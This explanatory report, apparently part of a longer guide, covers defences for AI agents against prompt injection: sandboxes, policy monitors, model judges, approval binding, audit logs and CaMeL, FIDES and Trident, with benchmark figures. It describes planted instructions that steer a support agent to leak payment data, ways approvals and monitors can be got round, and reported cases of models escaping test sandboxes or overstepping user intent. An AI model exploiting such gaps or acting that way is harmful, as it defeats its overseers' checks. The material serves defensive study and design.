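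The refund scripts then need a second sandbox inside the microVM, with no network access. Otherwise they could still read the framework's memory and saved conversations. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also advises separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data, so a company might start a fresh script sandbox for each ticket. But nesting can weaken the inner sandbox. To run inside an unprivileged container, Claude Code's sandbox needs a setting that considerably reduces its protection, so that arrangement is sensible only when the container already provides enough isolation.

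### Weak points at the boundary

A completely sealed sandbox is of little use, so designers add openings for files, network requests and messages. Semantic Kernel's file-transfer flaw involved one such opening, a helper function on the host that the model could call. Any helper outside the sandbox that accepts requests from inside should treat them as untrusted input. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, because they might otherwise add a program for Claude Code to run later with full access.

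Services on the same machine are another weak point because many accept local connections without a login. AutoGen Studio's flaw depended on such a service. On macOS, Claude Code has an optional setting that lets sandboxed commands connect to local services. Anthropic warns that a service without authentication, such as a debugger, could act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf. Access to Docker's control socket is worse because it effectively gives the command control of the host. Requiring authentication on local services takes little effort and also protects against ordinary malware.

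Sandboxes may also share a service, such as one that supplies software packages. If they can all write to it, they can exchange data through it, and if it has internet access, a flaw in it could extend that access to them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes from this incident that isolation must cover shared services and indirect routes as well as direct connections, and rejects the view that the incident proves containment useless against capable models.

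Simple configuration mistakes can also remove a boundary. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. A company should therefore test its sandbox from the inside by having the agent try to write to a forbidden folder and contact a forbidden host. Claude Code's documentation includes such a test. The agent has to run the commands itself, because commands a developer types usually run outside the sandbox.

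### What current products turn on by default

| | Codex on a developer's machine | Claude Code on a developer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | On | Off |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Off | Through a proxy, with an allowlist that starts empty |
| Writing files | Mainly the current workspace | Mainly the working folder |
| Leaving the sandbox | Codex asks for approval | Depends on the permission mode |

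Codex has the safer default, but developers can easily weaken it. If they turn on network access without turning on a separate proxy feature, commands can connect to any outside address. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in the sandbox, where it can contact expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Administrators can change this centrally, so that Claude Code refuses to start without the sandbox and can't retry a blocked command outside it. Anthropic's cloud sessions instead run in an isolated virtual machine, with a default network allowlist and a proxy that holds the user's GitHub token.

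Defaults matter because many people don't set up a sandbox themselves. In Prasakis's online survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and treats the result as an informal signal. Some Codex users may have had a sandbox without realising it. Respondents found sharing files between the host and the sandbox awkward, which suggests that making this easier could improve security more than a slightly stronger sandbox that people don't use.

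### Misuse of permitted connections

Isolation does not stop an agent from misusing a connection that its task needs. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on its allowlist, and that a broad entry such as github.com can let it leak data. An agent that can change a project folder can also put harmful code there for someone to run later. A sandbox also does not change what the model's provider receives, since the framework still sends it the prompts and the files the agent reads.

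Suppose the company runs the support agent in a microVM that can connect only to the model, the customer database and the mail service, and keeps all credentials in a proxy. The agent could still email a customer's payment history to a stranger, because the network rules allow each connection and the proxy adds the correct credential to each request. A stricter network rule can't stop this without cutting off the help desk's email, so the company has to check the message itself.

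## A policy check between the model and its tools

A program outside the model can check that message before it is sent. When the support agent calls its email tool, the program compares the recipient with the address on file for the customer who opened the ticket, and blocks the call if they differ. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor, and the rules it applies are its policy.

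*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a reference monitor between a model and its MCP tools, and lists the three classical requirements for such a monitor. Every action must pass through the monitor (complete mediation). The agent must have no way to change the monitor or its rules. The monitor must be simple enough for people to analyse and test.

Complete mediation is especially hard to achieve for agents. ARM is the only route from the model to the MCP server, so it receives every MCP call. But *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at this level covers only the actions an agent declares. If the support agent asks to run a refund script, the request doesn't show which files the script will open. The effects of a shell command are also often unclear from its text. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, therefore traces the system calls a command makes.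 It infers simpler actions from them, such as reading, copying or uploading, and checks these against the policy.

A check on system calls has the opposite weakness. It can detect that a program sent data to the mail server but not whose payment history the email contained. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to consist of several checkpoints, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, as long as together they cover every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. For the support agent, a gateway could check queries and emails while a sandbox confines the scripts. The gateway should run in its own process, as ARM does, so that a hostile script can't change the rules.

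### Two calls by the support agent

The monitor's inputs are the tool call, the user, the task and any earlier calls. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" leaves the decision to a person.

```
check(call, user, task, history):
    if a forbid rule matches:   return deny
    if an ask rule matches:     return ask
    if an allow rule matches:   return allow
    return deny
```

Suppose the company has added a narrow refund tool, and an administrator has written four rules.

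| Rule | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Send email | The recipient is not the address on file for the ticket's customer |
| Ask | Refund payment | An employee is handling the ticket, the payment belongs to its customer, and the history shows no refund of it |
| Allow | Look up payments | The payments belong to the ticket's customer |
| Allow | Send email | The ticket has an identified customer |

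An employee is handling the ticket from customer 1041, who was charged twice in March, and the model calls the refund tool for the second charge. No forbid rule covers refunds. The ask rule matches, so the framework pauses and shows the employee the call. If the employee approves, the refund enters the history. A repeated call would then match no rule, so the monitor would deny it. The monitor would also deny the refund at night, when no employee is involved.

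Next, a planted instruction leads the model to try to email a customer's payment history to a stranger. The forbid rule matches, so the monitor denies the call. The allow rule for email would have matched too, which is why the monitor checks forbid rules first.

The last line of the procedure denies any tool call the rules don't mention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sends such calls to a person instead. This blocks less useful work, but every gap in the rules then produces another approval request.

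### Progent's policy language and results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works in much this way. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an upper limit, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it gives the model a reason for the refusal so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

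Nobody could write a separate policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose updates as the agent learns more. This is risky because a proposal may draw on a tool result that contains planted text. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′ using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only if

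A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent treats any update that would allow a new call as an expansion, which needs approval. If the current policy lets an agent email anyone at a customer's firm, an update that limits it to one person there allows no new calls, so Progent applies it without approval. An update that removes ten permissions but adds one outside address needs approval because of the added address. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

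Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of workplace tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it.

To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues set the system to accept every expansion in these tests, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The reduction came from the rules the model wrote, and the initial policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion was slightly safer than accepting them all. Human review brought the rate to 0%, but the test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

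The tests mostly used GPT-4o, an old model that often followed the planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The absolute benefit is smaller for a model that resists more attacks, but Progent still stopped over 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only tool calls the task needs, such as one that steers a traveller towards a particular hotel. Companies can install it as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't check calls to built-in tools that don't use MCP. A company that needs every tool call checked would have to build Progent into the agent or remove those tools.

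### Separating the planner, gate, executor and auditor

After the monitor approves a call, something may change it before another component carries it out. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested an architecture that addresses this by dividing the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate returns allow, ask or deny, an executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The planner can submit a structured request with a named operation, full file paths and typed arguments, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command.

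Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. It protects an agent system only if the model that proposes tool calls can't influence the policy check that approves them.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases. These include 54 ordinary tasks and 117 workable attempts to get a forbidden command past the rules by writing it in an unusual way.

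| Configuration | Bypass attempts permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%, so a company that installed only the policy gate should not expect the lower figure. It also accounts for all the lost work. Jing attributes this loss to the gate allowing writes to folders that the sandbox blocked. Giving both the same list of writable folders should recover some of that work.

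The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox's behaviour. Jing also ran attempts against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that could test it, 5 (7.6%) took effect, but none were among the five the simulation had predicted. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than any prediction about a particular attack. All the tests ran on one Windows machine.

Jing also tested the simpler alternative of telling a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each judged 150 cases five times, at the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The gate always gives the same answer for the same action, policy and state.

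The models permitted between 89.8% and 100% of bypass attempts, but these figures overstate how often they failed. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent might approve its own request. The models had been told to ask for approval, so some of the counted failures were correct behaviour that would have protected a company with an employee on duty. The models' inconsistent answers are better evidence against relying on an instruction.

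### Who writes the policy

A monitor applies its policy even when the policy is wrong. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has machine-checked proofs, and notes that even this monitor can't enforce a rule missing from its policy.

Developers are well placed to write rules about individual tools, because they know which arguments make sense and which actions are irreversible. Administrators know the company's obligations, such as who may receive payment records. They can write rules in existing policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar, although these were not designed for agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can also depend on what led to an action, including earlier approvals.

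Progent accepts fixed rules from several parties in order of priority, so a policy written for one task can't permit what an administrator has forbidden. But a fixed allow rule also overrides the task's policy. If an administrator allows all payment lookups, the policy for a particular ticket can't limit them to one customer. Administrators should therefore use fixed rules mainly to forbid things. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also argues that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that having a model update them introduces new weaknesses.

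Users understand their own requests best, but they seem reluctant to settle permissions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* explains why users' own rules worked poorly in its experiment. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. They then approved most of what they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under this system, a person had approved 133.

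A model can translate a user's request into rules with almost no effort from the user, but the translation may be wrong. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, checked 21 proposed user permission systems for low user effort, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same decision every time. No system fully achieved all three. Of the twelve that reduced users' effort, five had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. The five commercial agents they examined, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, tended to offer either frequent permission prompts or a model reviewer that users could not easily inspect or control.

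The support agent doesn't need a model for this, because ordinary code can set its rules from the ticket's category and customer number. For an agent with more varied work, a model could propose a policy within limits that administrators set, but the model should not be able to widen that policy after reading outside text. In *Trident* (2026), for example, the system sends a call that the task's policy doesn't cover to the user instead of asking a model for a new rule.

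### Turning "do not share sensitive data" into conditions

A program can't apply the rule "do not share sensitive data" until someone defines its terms. For the help desk, "sensitive" might cover card numbers and payment records. "Share" has to include email attachments and web addresses that carry data, as well as the text of a message. The rule also needs an exception, because customers may see their own payments. An administrator might end up with this:

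- The agent's database view contains no card numbers.
- An email can go only to the address on file for the ticket's customer.
- An email can contain payment records only if they belong to that customer.

A program can easily check the first two conditions, but not the third, because a tool call doesn't show where the text of an email came from. The three conditions together still don't fully capture the original rule. For example, a customer may have mentioned an illness in an old ticket, which most people would consider sensitive even though it isn't a payment record.

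*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a good translation of a written rule into a formal policy as one where the two agree on every decision the system could face. Nobody can check this directly because the written rule is ambiguous. The paper proposes research on restricted forms of language and on ways to bound the remaining disagreement. In the meantime, a company can test a policy on past tickets and have employees label which tool calls the policy should have refused. This would find common mistakes but could miss rare ones.

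Some violations also develop over several steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then tries to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the monitor can detect the violation only if it has recorded how the agent made the file.

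### A second model as judge

A company could have a second language model judge each tool call, since a model can read a policy such as "do not share sensitive data" without anyone translating it into formal rules. But because the judge interprets natural language, an attacker can look for wording that misleads it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that no formal specification defines what such a judge will allow, so nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy. The judge therefore provides only probabilistic protection.

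Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for the judge in Claude Code's "auto mode". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive tool results, where planted text usually arrives, or the agent's own explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad call. A fast first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage reconsiders them.

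The complete judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is the most relevant to daily work, but 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

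A judge can still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting a production database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, as it was making auto mode the default. But the gap is large enough that the judge is probably better than a person who approves prompts out of habit. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

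In prompt injection tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when recent Claude models ran without auto mode's protections, so the models themselves had resisted nearly all of them. The benefit of adding a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

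A judge is therefore worth adding behind fixed rules, where it can catch harmful calls that no administrator anticipated. Its approval should never override a forbid rule. A judge also costs more to run than fixed rules. Jing's gate made no model calls, while the three models in that experiment cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

### When a person should decide

Human approval makes the most sense for actions that are hard to undo, could do serious damage and depend on facts the rules don't cover. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by reversibility and impact. The support agent can look up its customer's payments without asking, because a lookup changes nothing. A large refund should require approval. The policy can forbid emails to strangers outright, so those don't need an approval step.

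Some systems can make an action easier to undo. Kairos holds an action's effects in a staging area and decides later whether to release them. A help desk could similarly hold outgoing emails for a few minutes so that employees can review several together. If the monitor refuses a held action, it has to notify the agent, which may otherwise continue as though the action had gone through.

Every unnecessary prompt makes the important ones less effective. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But they reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they consider decisions about the whole task more carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, the share who rejected the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Let the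 Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A system that treats it as growing trust could therefore grant more permissions without good reason.

People also turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

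Better prompts help. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed them one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
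| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the plausible effect ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The fullest prompts also took at least twice as long as a short description, which is acceptable for five refunds a day but not for every command a coding agent runs.

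These volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, while Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real work is closer to the testers' situation, so Hossain and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often people would reject unsafe requests in daily use. The results also suggest that a company should use rules to settle routine calls and keep prompts for a small group of calls that people refuse fairly often.

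### Binding an approval to one call

Suppose an employee approves a £20 refund and the agent then changes the amount to £200. If the system recorded only that the employee had approved "a refund", the larger one would go through. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) compare this with European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs.

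A monitor can ensure that the approved call is the one that runs by storing the complete call before requesting approval. It computes a digest, a short value that changes if any part of the call changes, and attaches the approval to that digest. The executor then either runs the stored call or checks that the digest still matches just before running the call. The approval should expire after a short time and work only once.

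Jing's experiments show why each part matters. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, so someone could swap the file after approval. When the check also covered the file's contents, it blocked 90.3% of changes and misused approvals, up from 61.3%. Another version accepted the same approval more than once. Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design review had missed them.

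Existing software often lacks these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's loop. They could test whether an approval was tied to the action in eight of them, and in four of those the action could change after approval. They could test seven for a limit on how many approval requests an agent could send in one run. None had a limit, so an agent could keep asking until someone gave in.

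The person approving an action also has to see the actual tool call. If the agent writes the approval prompt, it can leave out an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action, and 98% when trusted code built the description from the call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't show how well employees would do. Asking for approval on a separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the same computer, so a company should fix the wording of its prompts before it buys devices.

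### What the log should record

When a customer's data leaks, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, and why the system allowed it. Jing cites guidance that an audit record should include the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data it used and how sensitive that data is, the operation, the policy's decision and a tamper-evident timestamp. The record should also include the call's exact arguments and the policy version, since the rules may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The log should include refused calls too, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

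The system should log each event when it happens and record the decision and the result separately. An approved refund can still fail at the payment provider, and someone who saw only the approval in the log could conclude that the customer had received the money.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. ARM also makes each log entry depend on the one before, so that later changes can be detected. A signed approval is stronger evidence, because an outsider can verify it without trusting the company's records, but Kodathala and colleagues found no runtime that produced one. Even a valid signature proves only that someone's device approved the call, not that the person read it.

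Log entries can also disappear without an attacker. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of records were lost, and with eight, 31.32% were lost. Making the processes take turns eliminated the loss, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

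## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent's plan

A tool call doesn't show where its text came from, so a monitor can't enforce the help desk's rule that an email may contain only the recipient's own payment records. The monitor also can't distinguish an email that an employee requested from one prompted by a sentence in a ticket. Several designs address both problems by limiting what outside text can influence. Because a model may follow a planted instruction, these designs keep the model that reads outside text from choosing the agent's actions.

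### Two models with separate jobs

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

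Suppose a user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model sends the command to do so. Because the privileged model receives only the names of the two texts and not their contents, an instruction in the email could corrupt the summary but couldn't add a tool call.

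Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is one of them and show it to the privileged model. Later designs rely heavily on this exception.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap two years later. Suppose a user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The agent still follows its original plan, but it sends the document to the wrong person.

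### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

The DeepMind researchers closed this gap with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time.

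Suppose an employee asks the support agent to check whether the customer who opened ticket 88 paid twice, and to email them the answer. The privileged model sees this request and the tool definitions, but not the ticket. It might write this plan:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(88)
month    = quarantined("Which month is this about?", ticket.text)
payments = look_up_payments(ticket.customer, month)
reply    = quarantined("Answer the customer", ticket.text, payments)
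send_email(ticket.address, reply)
```

As the plan runs, the interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tags, those that record a value's sources and those that record who may read it. Here the customer number and email address come from the ticketing system, which the company trusts. The month comes from the customer's text, so its source is tagged as the customer. The reply depends on both the ticket and the payment records, so it carries the tags of both.

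Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy function, which allows or denies the call. The company's rule for email could require that the address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message, and this email would meet both conditions.

If the ticket contains an instruction to send the payment history to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it and write something odd in the reply. But the model can't send anything, and the plan already sets the recipient. If the plan had taken the address from the ticket's text, CaMeL would have recorded the customer as the address's source, and the policy could block the call or require a check with the employee. The readers tag also catches ordinary mistakes. If a badly written plan put customer 1042's payments in a reply to customer 1041, CaMeL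 would block the email because customer 1041 is not a permitted reader of those payments. CaMeL can therefore enforce the condition on payment records.

CaMeL relies on the request being trusted, so it is harder to use at night, when the only request is the customer's ticket. The company could write a fixed request for each category of ticket and use ordinary code to choose among them. This would work for double charges but not for an unusual complaint.

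Tags on values also miss some influence. Suppose a plan emails a manager if the ticket is urgent. The customer can't change the address or the message, but can influence whether the agent sends it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a plan with this kind of branch to show that tags that follow only data are not always enough. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags whatever depends on a branch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their labels, states the guarantee such a system should give: changing untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted.

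### How labels combine and spread

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which security researchers have studied since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out its basic rule. If a program computes an output from inputs x and y, then

label(output) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join operator, written ⊔, combines two labels into the least restrictive label that satisfies the restrictions of both. The output is untrusted if either input is untrusted, its sources include everyone who contributed to either input, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. For example, if customer 1041 and the fraud team may read a ticket, but only the fraud team may read the team's notes on the case, then only the fraud team may read a summary of the two.

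The rule is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context influenced an answer. The safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of the entire context. Once the support agent has read one ticket, its context is untrusted, and so is every tool call it makes afterwards. *Trident* notes that in an ordinary program, the influence of a branch ends where the branch ends. An agent that decides again after each step has no such end point, so its labels only become more restrictive, which researchers call "label creep".

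Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these designs use. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (a workspace with email and calendars, a bank, a travel service and Slack) and 36 goals that an attacker might pursue through text planted in the data. The researchers took a simple GPT-4o agent, added labels, and blocked consequential actions that depended on untrusted data. This stopped every attack that would have broken the policy. But even without attacks, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. It hardly fell for travel tasks, because the policy let many of their tools use untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked.

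### FIDES and controlled exceptions

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, reduces label creep by hiding data from the planning model. Unlike CaMeL, it calls the planner after every step. When part of a tool's output has a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. For a ticket, the planner could receive the customer number but not the message.

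The planner can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it without making the planner's own context untrusted. If the planner reads the contents itself, its context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks later actions that require a trusted context.

Willison had allowed an exception that falls between these options, in which the planner asks the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, which leaves no room for a planted instruction. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no but block the same action if it is based on an untrusted sentence. If the planner asks whether a customer wants a refund, the customer can still choose the answer but can't use it to specify a bank account.

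On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack under way, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks across the four settings, 8 percentage points more than the simple agent with labels. No attack broke the policy. With policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the simple agent, so hiding the data prevented most of the harm and the policy stopped the rest. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables better and widened FIDES's lead to 16 points. The tested version left out fixed-type answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so these results provide little evidence of how well that exception works.

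FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak, because its guarantee covers only data that flows directly into a tool call. Someone who sees which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that led to those choices.

A person can also make an exception by endorsing a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES. Its planner has access to the policies and can ask the user for an endorsement. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

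Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to such systems. Those tests made the defended agents work without any approvals, but compared them with undefended agents that would in practice need a person to approve every consequential action. When the researchers counted only tasks completed without human help, using OpenAI's o3-mini, the undefended agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. This correction is fair because approvals take people's time.

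The test counted approvals in runs without attacks, so it did not measure one risk of endorsement. If the user overlooks a hostile line in an endorsed email, the agent may act on that line several times without asking again. Endorsement therefore suits a short list from a colleague better than a long document from a stranger.

### Trident's influence budgets

FIDES considers each fixed-type answer separately, but an agent that asks fifty yes-or-no questions about a ticket lets the ticket's author make fifty choices. Trident, published in November 2026, keeps a running total across answers.

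It uses three models. The planner chooses actions and never reads untrusted text, which goes to a data model that has no tools. Before the agent reads any outside data, the policy model writes rules for the task using only the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy from the company's administrator. A reference monitor checks the output of all three models.

Some rules need details that arrive later, so the administrator can write templates with blanks. The help desk could have a template for one refund of up to the amount paid, to the card on the customer's record. Trident fills in the card from that record, never from the ticket.

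When the planner queries untrusted text, it must specify the permitted answers. If there are n of them, the monitor counts log₂ n bits against an influence budget, β. The planner cannot read free text, but it can still put a drafted reply into an email. An attacker may also be able to make a query or tool call fail, which would pass information to the planner. The monitor therefore counts one bit against a feedback budget, σ, for any outcome that hidden data could affect.

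Suppose the planner sends one query that asks whether a ticket reports a double charge and which of four categories it belongs to. The answers cost 1 + 2 = 3 bits of influence. The outcome of the query costs one bit of feedback, and so does the outcome of the refund call that follows. If β is 3 and σ is 2, the number of different sequences of proposals, calls and outcomes that an attacker can bring about is at most

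2^(β + σ) = 2⁵ = 32

With both budgets at zero, nothing in the ticket can change the sequence.

The bound becomes loose very quickly. On the researchers' own benchmark, the median run used 19–26 bits of influence and 5–10 bits of feedback, depending on the model, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. The budgets in the main tests were too high to have any effect, so those results came from the sealed text, the rules and user approval. When the researchers replayed the GPT-4.1 runs with each budget capped at 32 bits, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. For a help desk, a budget probably makes most sense as a limit on runs with far more questions than usual.

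The researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove two properties that hold however badly the models behave. The first is that every call the agent makes, including any that a user has approved, complies with the root policy, and that outside text can't rewrite the rules. The second is the bound on sequences.

The proofs cover a formal model of the monitor and assume that every tool call passes through it, that tools correctly report what they read and change, and that the approval screen is trustworthy. The researchers used another tool to verify only selected routines in the Python code. The proofs don't cover whether the root policy is sensible, whether a document is true, or whether the agent keeps secrets. For example, an agent that accepts a meeting invitation reveals that its user is free at that time.

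### Measured trade-offs

The Trident paper also tests CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, the monitor that has a model write and update its rules, on AgentDojo and a new 45-task benchmark called ReplanInject. In 43 of the ReplanInject tasks, part of the plan depends on outside content that also contains the attack. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data in this way.

In the table, the first percentage in each cell is for GPT-4.1 and the second for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Costs are for GPT-4.1.

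| Benchmark | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 34.1% / 0.0% | 56.9% / 86.8% | $0.012 |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 46.4% / 50.8% | $0.034 |
| AgentDojo | FIDES | 0.1% / 0.0% | 26.8% / 39.1% | $0.025 |
| AgentDojo | FIDES with approvals | 3.1% / 0.0% | 46.0% / 83.9% | $0.026 |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 4.6% / 0.0% | 64.0% / 85.1% | $0.028 |
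| AgentDojo | Trident | 0.1% / 0.0% | 64.0% / 82.4% | $0.119 |
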